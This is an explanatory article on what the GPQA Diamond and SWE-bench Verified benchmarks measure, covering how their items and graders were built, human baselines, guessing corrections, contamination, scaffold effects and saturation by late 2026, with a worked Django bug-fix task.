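# What GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified measure, and why a single benchmark score can mislead

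## What a benchmark score is, and where these two stand

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, used to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified are two of the best-known benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and the AI system has to fix the code. In 2025, companies often quoted a score on one or both when they announced a new model. As of late 2026, the best models score more than 95% on each, and some organisations have stopped running them.

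### A physics question and a bug report

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, includes a sample physics question. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which of four energy differences would let someone tell them clearly apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts? A short-lived state's energy is blurred by roughly the reduced Planck constant (about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by its lifetime, which gives about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. The answer is 10⁻⁴, the only option larger than the blur, though someone who doesn't know this relation still has a one-in-four chance of guessing it.

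OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an example from the benchmark based on a bug report for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Django's rule for checking that a username contains only permitted characters ended in the symbol `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so a name with an invisible line break at the end got through. The project fixed this in two places by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. In the benchmark, the AI system gets the bug report and a copy of the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, meaning a proposed change to the code. Software tests that the system is never shown then run on the changed code, and the system succeeds only if all of them pass.

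Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the grader is whatever determines whether an answer counts as right. GPQA Diamond uses an answer key and a small text-matching rule that finds the chosen letter in the model's reply. SWE-bench Verified uses a set of tests. The headline figure is usually single-try accuracy, the share of items a model gets right with one attempt at each. One science question is worth about half a percentage point on GPQA Diamond, and one bug report is worth a fifth of a point on SWE-bench Verified.

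A model answers a science question in one written reply. To fix a bug, it works as an agent, repeatedly using tools and seeing the results until it submits its work. In Vals AI's runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) per question on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the model used about 1.09 million tokens and took nearly ten minutes per coding task.

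A scaffold is the software that gives a model prompts, tools and limits during a task, and changing it can change the score. Vals AI ran most models in mini-SWE-agent, a bare scaffold whose only tool is a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks that way and 76.4% inside Codex, the company's own coding product. The benchmark's makers, SWE-bench, use the same bare scaffold to compare models, since their full leaderboard mixes different kinds of systems. The research group Epoch AI reports on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, that scores improved significantly after a February 2026 overhaul of the scaffold, test environment and token limits. A SWE-bench Verified score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, so it's risky to compare one tester's score for a model with another tester's score for a rival.

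### Three claims behind one number

People quote scores like these in support of claims that reach very different distances:

- The model did well on these items.
- The model has the ability that the items sample, such as answering hard science questions or fixing bugs in Python projects.
- The model will be useful in a given job, such as a chemist's or a software developer's.

Each step down that list needs its own evidence. Checks on the answer key and the tests help show how the model did on the items. Fresh items and other tests of the same skill help show whether it has the ability. Evidence that it is useful in a job has to come from the job or something very close to it.

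A score can misstate even how a model did on the benchmark's own items, because the answer key may be wrong or the tests may reject a correct patch. Occasionally it is also unclear which model produced the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions under the company's protective policies, and Vals AI ran it with an optional setting that sends refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The GPQA Diamond score was 93.18% with that setting on and, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied the correct answers to more than a third of the benchmark's questions, and these were credited to Fable 5. The higher figure fairly describes what a customer with that setting gets, but neither figure measures how much science Fable 5 knows.

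Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data, can make a benchmark score misleading as a measure of ability. Memorised answers still count as correct, so the score is accurate for those items but may not predict how the model would do on new ones. Inferring ability from a score also depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Even an uncontaminated test can have low construct validity if its items cover only a small part of that ability.

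Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, defended a fairly generous reading of GPQA Diamond on the group's podcast. He argued that unless a model was trained on the test, one that does well on it should also solve other self-contained science problems at graduate level, including ones that take an expert in the field. His claim goes no further, because the benchmark was never built to measure how much this would help a working scientist. His colleague Tom Adamczewski agreed that success should carry over to very similar tasks, but pointed out that it is hard to say what counts as very similar. That seems the right worry to have about the phrase "PhD-level science", which people often attach to this benchmark. The questions are at that level, but each is fully stated, with the right answer among four options, and much of a doctorate consists of getting a problem into that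 kind of shape.

The two disagreed more about usefulness. Adamczewski said that people told in 2020 that AI would solve questions like these would naturally have forecast far larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared when models scored about 50% on GPQA. Burnham replied that, in the longer view, the benchmark was a sign of something big, given how much money and effort society has since put into AI. This defence of the benchmark looks weak to the extent that investors were also watching products and revenue, and their spending can't be traced to a set of science questions. Adamczewski's evidence is only one person's misjudged forecast, though many others seem to have made the same mistake.

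Burnham passed on an observation about software from Florian Brand, who worked with Epoch AI on a review of benchmarks for office work. Fixing a bug is a self-contained task. Models became good at such tasks, and developers now spend much more of their time delegating and managing than writing code, but the profession as a whole has not been automated. A high score for fixing reported bugs is compatible with both the change in developers' work and the lack of full automation.

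### How the scores rose

GPQA came out at the end of 2023. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-3.5 gets 30.6%, not much better than guessing, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gets 50.3%. The benchmark probably became popular largely because it left models plenty of room to improve, had few questions, and could be graded by checking one letter per answer. Scores then rose with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1, an early one, gets 73.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gets 91.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, gets 95.45%.

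OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on August 13, 2024, as a human-checked subset of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted a more reliable measure of how well models complete software work on their own, an ability it was tracking as a risk. Other developers adopted the benchmark, and by OpenAI's account it became a standard metric in releases of leading models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), for example, opens with a few sentences of praise for the model, followed immediately by a chart of SWE-bench Verified scores in which Opus 4.5 ranks first.

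Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 23, 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. On that date, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting the benchmark, citing faulty tests and contamination, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

The slowdown turned out to be temporary. A June table of developers' own figures in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%, Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Vals AI's own runs gave identical scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so generous self-reporting doesn't explain the rise. Claude Opus 5 then reached 97.0% at Vals AI, or 485 of the 500 tasks. The record had climbed 16 points in little more than half a year. Better engineering could produce such a climb, but so could greater familiarity with these particular tasks and their quirks, and the score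 alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

### Standings in late 2026

The most useful recent figures come from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that run their own tests. Vals AI last updated both of its leaderboards on September 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is undated, but it links to a version of the company's overall index that the company replaced on October 27, so its figures are probably from September or October.

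| Benchmark | Tester | Date | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Artificial Analysis | Undated, probably autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 96.3%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Vals AI | September 1, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 95.45%; GPT-5.6 Sol 95.20%; Grok 4.6 94.70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Vals AI | September 1, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 97.00%; DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.40%; GPT-5.6 Sol 96.20% |

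Both benchmarks are near saturation, meaning that leading models score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's top two models are half a question apart, and eleven models are within four and a half questions of each other. Half-question gaps are possible because Vals AI asks each question both with and without worked examples and apparently averages the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.4% with one tester and 95.3% with the other, a larger gap than that between Vals AI's top two. Differences this small are not a sound basis for choosing between models.

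Four tasks separate the top three models on SWE-bench Verified. Scores below them are still spread out, with many models from the first half of 2026 between 70% and 83%, so the benchmark can still distinguish strong models from middling ones. Vals AI has nevertheless archived both benchmarks as saturated and no longer runs new models on them.

### Who still reports them

Anthropic has moved away from the two benchmarks more gradually than OpenAI. A system card (the long document that accompanies a model's release) that it published in early 2026 gave each benchmark its own section. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company reported 94% on GPQA Diamond for those models and said it considered the benchmark saturated. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, still has a section on SWE-bench Verified and related benchmarks but none on GPQA Diamond.

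Among outside testers, Epoch AI keeps its SWE-bench Verified results online under the label "Flawed". Artificial Analysis lists GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations" in its account of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Version 5 of the company's index combines nine other evaluations and includes neither benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that version, it stressed that 60% of the index now relies on private test sets or held-out answers, which makes contamination much less likely.

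Model announcements have also shifted to newer benchmarks. The results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published on November 24 for a model built specifically for coding, lists five coding benchmarks but not SWE-bench Verified. On one of the five, FrontierCode 2.0, the eight models in the table score between 19.9% and 47.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) highlights another newer test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the new model scores 70.6% and its predecessor, Sonnet 5, scores 10.3%. Sonnet 5 had already scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified at Vals AI, so a successor could gain at most 20.4 points on that benchmark.

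## How GPQA Diamond was built and tested on people

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023 with 448 questions. GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 of them. The team made GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they can't easily check. They argued, in a passage quoted on Doug Belshaw's blog, that the questions were hard enough for such research even on models far more capable than the best public ones of the time.

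An experiment of that kind needs a capable person who can't work out the answer and a researcher who knows it. A model proposes an answer, the person decides whether to trust it, and the researcher checks whether that decision was right. This is why the GPQA team wanted questions that skilled, motivated people would get wrong.

### From 448 questions to 198

Independent accounts of the method agree on the main steps:

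1. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote a question with four answer options.
2. Two other specialists in the same field answered it and considered whether the question and its official answer were sound.
3. Skilled people from other fields tried it, with unrestricted access to the web and an incentive to do well.

"Google-proof" refers to the last step. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA Diamond as test material, reports that the non-specialists spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right. The newsletter From the New World describes them as PhD candidates in other subjects. Many of the relevant facts are presumably in textbooks and papers online, but an outsider has to know which ones to look for and how to use them. The label means little for a language model, which may have been trained on the same papers.

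For Diamond, the team kept questions that both specialists got right and most non-specialists got wrong. Diamond is probably easier for specialists than the rest of GPQA, because the team dropped the questions that either specialist got wrong. People often call it the hardest part of GPQA, which is true for non-specialists. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and only 19 in biology. Each biology question therefore changes a model's biology score by more than five percentage points, and the overall score depends mostly on chemistry and physics.

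### What the human scores refer to

Specialists answered 65% of the full set of 448 questions correctly. A figure of 74% is also reported for the same specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as their accuracy after discounting questions they later judged to be flawed. But From the New World and Belshaw both quote the GPQA team's own explanation, which is about specialists who made a mistake because the question was hard and who didn't dispute the official answer. On that reading, the 74% allows for specialists' mistakes and isn't evidence that the questions were flawed.

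Balachandran and colleagues give the specialists' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. R&D World reports that Stanford University's AI Index uses almost the same number, 81.2%, as its "expert human validator" baseline, so the figure seems to come from the people who had checked the questions. Their accuracy would be 100% if both specialists had picked the right option on every Diamond question, so presumably the team also included some questions that a specialist answered wrongly before accepting the official answer.

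Even 81% probably overstates the specialists' accuracy, because the team used their answers to choose the questions. Suppose all 448 questions were equally hard and any specialist had a 65% chance of answering each one correctly. Two specialists would both be right on about 42% of them (0.65 × 0.65), or 189 questions. They would have a perfect score on those 189, but a third specialist would still have only a 65% chance on each. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the selected ones should be somewhat easier for a new specialist too, but that specialist should still score lower than the people whose answers decided the selection. The same filter understates non-specialists' accuracy on Diamond, because it removes questions that most of them happened to get right.

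A fairer baseline needs people who had no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs in 2024 to compare with its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 was the first model to outscore such experts on Diamond, but says this shows only that o1 is better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. A Nature news story, excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, puts the experts just under 70% and o1 at 78%. In OpenAI's table, o1 scored 78.0% when it answered each question 64 times and submitted the most common answer, and 77.3% with one attempt per question.

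A score of just under 70%, a little above 65% and well below 81%, is about what we would expect from the selection effect. It isn't conclusive evidence of that effect, though, because the text of OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts, how the company found them, or whether each one answered only questions in their own field. A physicist with a doctorate is a non-specialist on a question about organic synthesis. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report all of this when they compare a model with experts, and warns that small groups give noisy baselines.

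| Accuracy | Questions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | All 448 | Specialists in the question's field |
| 74% | All 448 | The same specialists, with an allowance for mistakes |
| 34% | All 448 | Skilled people from other fields, with web access |
| 81.2–81.3% | Diamond, 198 | Specialists who had validated the questions |
| Just under 70% | Diamond, 198 | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI |
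| 25% | Either set | Blind guessing |

These figures get mixed up because both question sets are called GPQA and the higher scorers are all called "experts". Artificial Analysis, for example, describes Diamond as 198 questions on which PhD experts score 65% and non-experts 34%, but both percentages are for the full set. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) gives a range of 60–80% for graduate-level experts, which is wide enough to include nearly all of the expert figures.

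The choice of baseline mattered most in early 2025. Balachandran and colleagues measured o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 76% to 78% on Diamond. Those models scored higher than OpenAI's recruits but lower than the original validators, so whether they were "better than PhD experts" depended on which group of experts was used for comparison. The best current models score above all of these baselines.

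### Correcting for guessing

With four options, some correct answers are luck. The usual correction supposes that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then:

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to *k* = (4*a* − 1)/3

An accuracy of 96% gives a *k* of about 94.7%. On Diamond, this would mean about 187 questions known and 11 guessed, with two or three of the guesses correct. The correction grows as accuracy falls. On the full set, it lowers the specialists' score from 65% to 53% and the non-specialists' from 34% to 12%, so the gap between them grows from 31 points to 41.

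The formula's weakest point is its assumption that a model either can solve a question or guesses at random among all four options. A model that can't solve a question may still be able to rule out two of the options. If it could always do that, half its guesses would be right, and 96% accuracy would mean that it could solve only 92% of the questions. A misconception can have the opposite effect, leading the model to a tempting wrong option so that it gets fewer than one in four of the unsolved questions right. If it chose a wrong option every time it couldn't solve a question, none of its correct answers would come from luck, and *k* would be the full 96%. The formula also assumes that the answer key is right, which isn't always so.

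Guessing inflates scores more when a test allows several attempts. Balachandran and colleagues ran each model five times per question and also calculated a "best-of-5" score, which counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is right. By that measure GPT-4o, which has no special training in step-by-step reasoning, came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average on single attempts. This doesn't support their inference that even a conventional model is very likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's, because the questions have only four options. Someone who picked at random five times would hit the right answer at least once on 76% of questions (1 − 0.75⁵), which is already in the range of the best reasoning models in that study. GPT-4o was certainly doing more than picking at random, but we can't tell from its best-of-5 score how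 much more.

### Knowledge or reasoning

Writers have long disagreed about what kind of ability the benchmark measures. R&D World describes GPQA as a test of multi-step reasoning rather than recall. From the New World argues nearly the opposite. Its essay says that if the questions were chosen so that clever generalists fail, then GPQA by definition tests highly specific expertise, and companies are wrong to present it as a reasoning benchmark.

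The non-specialists could presumably reason but lacked training in the field, so the argument is right that most of the questions require specialist knowledge, though it doesn't establish that knowledge is enough. In a comment under the essay, a reader with a doctorate in organic chemistry suspected that most organic chemists would never reach the answer to one question, which was 16, without writing out all the possibilities. Only a specialist would know what to write out, but one who skipped that step would probably still get the question wrong.

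OpenAI's results by subject suggest that training a model to reason at length helps a great deal in physics and less in chemistry and biology. It shouldn't help much with questions that test only recall. Between GPT-4o and o1, single-try accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry and from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology, where the gain amounts to between one and two questions. The two models may differ in more than their reasoning, though. Balachandran and colleagues found a similar pattern, with every reasoning model more than 25% better in physics than in the other two subjects. They tentatively suggest that this is because many physics questions break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge or on procedures particular to the field.

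Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, tried to separate reasoning from knowledge. They wrote 144 pairs of short science problems that need the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, the first problem asks for the pressure of a gas and the second for the pH of a weak acid, and the solver answers each by recalling a formula, putting in the numbers and calculating. If a model improved because it reasoned better, it should improve on both problems in a pair. Across five comparisons of a reasoning model or mode with a standard one, 63 of the 69 pairs that showed any improvement showed it on only one problem. The paper concludes that 91.3% of the gains depend on knowledge.

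That number is weak evidence, because a result close to 91% could come from noise alone. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 problems and lost 9, and Qwen3-32B gained 21 and lost 20. Since the gains and losses nearly cancel, many of them are probably due to chance, which would rarely affect both halves of the same pair.

In the same study, the reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond but lost to it by 24.7 points on the new paired problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the reversal to Diamond's conceptual depth and longer derivations. However, about 23% of all their requests failed to return a valid response, and they capped the length of replies, which tends to hurt models that reason at length. Their 56.1% score for o3-mini on Diamond is about 20 points below the score Balachandran's team reported, perhaps partly because of different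 settings. Unfinished answers may explain much of o3-mini's loss on the paired problems, and its lead on Diamond may well be an underestimate.

In a more informative experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) improved two small models in two ways, described in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. One was to train the models on worked maths and science solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The other was to leave the models unchanged but put relevant facts before each question, extracted from DeepSeek-R1's own attempt at it. The scores fit the full GPQA set of 448 questions rather than Diamond (35.27%, for instance, is 158 out of 448).

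| GPQA accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Trained on worked solutions | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Given relevant facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Both | 54.5% | 54.7% |

Supplying facts helped more than training, which supports the view that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, at least for models this small. Training still added 7 to 11 points once the facts were supplied, so it wasn't the only one. The experiment may not cleanly separate lack of knowledge from other obstacles, because the facts came from a strong model's attempt at the same question, and knowing which facts matter is a good part of solving it. However, Li and colleagues checked the facts from 300 attempts by hand and found none that gave away the answer.

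They also trained versions of the models on mathematics alone. These scored higher on GPQA than the originals, by 4 points for Qwen and 8 for Llama, even though the training contained no science. When the researchers tested the models directly on the facts that the maths-trained versions had used, the originals got about as many right. So the training seems to have made the models better at retrieving facts they had already learned when a question required them. This ability is hard to classify as either knowledge or reasoning, and a GPQA score combines it with both.

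## How SWE-bench Verified turns bug reports into graded tasks

Specialists wrote GPQA's questions for the benchmark, while SWE-bench's tasks come from work that programmers had already published on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. Fixes often come with new tests, short programs that check how the code behaves. A merged pull request can therefore supply both a solution that the maintainers accepted and tests for grading other attempts.

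### From pull requests to tasks

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a script looked for phrases such as "fixes #24") and changed at least one test file, which left 11,407 candidates. Each candidate's changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the rest of its changes became the gold patch, the human-written fix that serves as the reference solution.

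The SWE-bench team then checked whether each candidate worked as a task. They restored the project's code to its state before the pull request, installed it and ran the new tests, then applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. If the code wouldn't install, or if no test changed from failing to passing, they dropped the candidate. They also tried to drop candidates whose tests call functions or classes that only the gold patch introduces, since even a good programmer couldn't guess those names from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests.

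The best model Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to work from a few files that a keyword search had picked out and write each patch in one reply, without running any code. They suggested agents as a direction for later research.

### Which tests count

Running the tests before and after the gold patch sorts them into four groups:

| Before the gold patch | After the gold patch | Name | Role in grading |
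|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass | Must pass |
| Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass | Must still pass |
| Fails | Fails | Fail-to-fail | None |
| Passes | Fails | Pass-to-fail | None |

Fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone, and pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken something that worked before. The median task in the original set has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

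To grade a model's patch, the benchmark's software restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the results counts as failed. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test therefore gets no credit, the same as submitting no patch.

A model can fix the bug in its own way, because the grader doesn't compare its patch with the gold patch. But the grader runs only tests from files that the original pull request edited, so a patch could break a part of the program those tests don't cover and still pass. Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests doesn't guarantee reliable code, and found that models' fixes were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

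### One Django task from start to finish

The task django__django-11451 is named after the project and the number of the pull request that contains the fix. Django's mailing-list notice of the ticket (2019) links to that pull request. Aymeric Augustin, a Django contributor, had reported the problem on Django's bug tracker under the title *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*.

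A Django site can offer several ways to log in. Augustin noticed that when someone used a different method, the standard password login could still run, with no username and no password. It searched the database for a user with no username, which Django doesn't allow, and then ran the password hasher, a deliberately slow calculation that scrambles passwords. Augustin suggested stopping early, with two lines of code:

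`if username is None or password is None:`
`    return`

The ticket also covers a possible security objection. Django runs the hasher even for usernames that don't exist, so that an attacker can't tell from the response time which usernames exist. Augustin argued that this concern doesn't extend to different login methods, since they take different amounts of time anyway.

An agent working from this ticket first has to find the right place in the code, which averages about 6,400 files and 400,000 lines for a Django task in the original SWE-bench. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) summarizes one agent's work on the other Django login bug, the one with the invisible line break. The agent traced the problem to the `$` symbol, found the two classes that used it and ran a quick script to confirm the fault. It then changed both classes and ran Django's login tests, all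 494 of which passed. It also replaced the symbol at the start of the pattern, which the project's own fix had left unchanged, but this doesn't affect the grade as long as usernames behave as the tests require.

The same routine on 11451 would lead to `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. An agent could search for the function named in the issue's title, call it without a username to see the pointless query, add the same two lines Augustin did, and run the existing tests, but it could not run the hidden ones.

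The search is often much harder than that. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 150 of the 500 tasks. Its runs took 61 steps on average, where a step is one action and its result. They then restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs to find where its chance of success fell most. In 35 of the 47, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. On one task for the charting library Matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from the point where it had just read one class, but in none of 32 from the point where it had moved on to look in the wrong one. The method often can't identify the exact step, but the results suggest that agents go wrong on many tasks while they are still reading the code.

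Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release, includes the new test for 11451. It calls the login function with no credentials, with only a username and with only a password, and each time requires zero database queries and zero runs of the hasher. Several reasonable-looking patches would fail:

- Checking only for a missing username, as the title suggests, would fail the new test, because a username without a password would still trigger a query.
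- Putting Augustin's two lines at the very top of the function would break sites where people log in with an email address. The function looks for that address a moment later, and another test in the file covers this case.
- Deleting the slow hasher call would fail a test that requires it to run once for a username that doesn't exist.

Augustin's two lines, in the right place, avoid all three problems. Django adopted them unchanged, and a user called heindrickdumdum0217 later quoted them from Django's code in *Security concerrn in ModelBackend*.

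An agent could therefore solve this task by copying the answer out of the issue and putting it in the right place. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, discusses critics who call such hints "solution leak" and say they make the benchmark unrealistic and too easy. Brand and Denain reply that suggested fixes are common in real bug reports and that many projects ask for them. That is a good answer to the claim that the benchmark is unrealistic, but it doesn't make the task any harder. A pass on 11451 is evidence that an agent can find a function and follow a sensible suggestion, but only weak evidence that it could have diagnosed the problem itself.

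### The 2024 review

By August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench. OpenAI suspected that some of the remaining tasks were impossible, and gave an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting, and the maintainers decided to phase the setting out. The hidden test therefore requires a warning with particular wording, including the version in which the setting will disappear. The maintainers agreed on that wording in a discussion that the agent never sees.

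To find such tasks, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's makers and recruited 93 software developers with Python experience. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers then reviewed 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the 2,294. They didn't have to know the 12 projects beforehand, but they had time to study the code.

Three developers independently reviewed each task. They rated two possible faults from 0 (none) to 3 (severe):

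- The issue is too vague for someone to know what a correct solution would be.
- The fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions.

The annotators also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major problem in a text box. OpenAI discarded a task if even one of the three annotators rated either fault 2 or 3, or reported another major problem. OpenAI accepted that this strict rule would remove some good tasks.

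The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and the review removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI selected the final 500 from the roughly 540 tasks that remained, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rise came from the new set's larger share of quick fixes. But average scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, which OpenAI took as a sign that the review had removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones. The review probably removed both, because a vague issue can make a task harder without making it impossible, and an estimate of how long the fix takes wouldn't necessarily reflect that.

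### What "Verified" certifies

The "Verified" label means that three developers read the task and none of them reported a serious fault. SWE-bench's website makes the stronger claim that reviewers ensured that "the test patches are correct". In their second rating, the reviewers judged whether the tests were too strict. They had no rating for tests lenient enough to pass a wrong patch, though they could mention this in the text box. The review therefore protects better against failing a good patch than against passing a bad one.

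Having three people review each task also gives limited protection against unfair tests, because the reviewers would tend to miss the same faults. For example, a test may depend on a convention that only the project's maintainers know, and three outsiders could all think it looked fair. If each reviewer independently had a 70% chance of noticing a fault, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time, but shared gaps in knowledge would make that more likely. Later audits did find faulty tests among the 500 tasks.

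The label means that developers checked the tasks, so it also doesn't mean that a particular model hasn't seen them before. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen material from these public projects. For the original benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues had a partial remedy, which was that anyone could use their mostly automatic method to collect issues newer than a model's training data. Having three people read every task makes such updates much more expensive, and SWE-bench Verified has remained a fixed list.

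### What the 500 tasks contain

Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, according to Brand and Denain. A model that solved every Django task and nothing else would score almost 50%. Django, SymPy (algebra), Sphinx (documentation), Matplotlib and scikit-learn together supply more than 80% of the tasks. The five smallest projects contribute about 8%.

Django's share was 37% in the original SWE-bench, so the review made the benchmark less varied. The share may have risen because Django's fixes tend to be small and easy to describe. In the original set, they change 18.5 lines on average, compared with 32.8 for all projects.

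The reviewers' time estimates give the clearest picture of how large the tasks are. They assume an experienced engineer who can work out the solution. Brand and Denain compared them with the number of lines that the gold patches change:

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share of the 500 | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
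| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | Under 1% | Not given |

About 91% of the tasks are estimated to take less than an hour, up from 78% in the original benchmark. The share rose because large jobs are harder to specify fully in an issue, so a strict filter for clarity removes more large jobs than small ones. Raykar, in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, gives a median of four changed lines per fix. The median in the original set was about 15.

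The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain describe a small check by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which engineers fixed six of the tasks. Four had estimates of under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole table. It also isn't clear how well the engineers knew the code, and someone new to a project could easily spend an hour finding the few lines to change.

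Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9% and refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 4%. The boundaries between these types are loose. For example, Django's tracker classes Augustin's ticket as "Cleanup/optimization", because logging in worked correctly and the unnecessary query only wasted time.

The tasks are also getting old. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were 12 years old when Brand and Denain reviewed them in June 2025. None is more recent than 2023. Some concern the move from Python 2 to Python 3, which Python programmers completed years ago. Programmers normally work with some old code, so the tasks are still somewhat realistic, but they rarely use newer features of the language. Because the issues are old, their fixes have also had many chances to appear in models' training data.

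### Work that never comes up

All the projects are public and written in Python. Most are libraries or tools for other programmers, and Raykar points out that none are web applications, though one of them, Django, is a toolkit for building them. Many programmers work on private code that no model has seen, perhaps in several languages at once.

Other omissions come from the format. For Augustin's ticket, most of the thinking took place before the point where the agent starts. Augustin noticed a strange query while writing tests for another program, worked out where it came from, and judged that removing it wouldn't create a security problem. Another contributor, Claude Paroz, agreed that the change was worth making and accepted the ticket. An agent working on the benchmark doesn't have to do any of this. It also can't ask Augustin what the change should do when only the password is missing.

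Settling requirements is a large part of many programming jobs. Customers and managers often don't know exactly what they want, or want things that conflict, and a programmer has to find this out by talking to them. The 2024 review removed issues that were too vague to have a clear solution. This was necessary for fair grading, but it also removed the tasks most like this part of the job. Raykar counts agreeing on a good specification and turning it into useful interfaces (the points where parts of a program connect) among the most valuable things a software engineer does.

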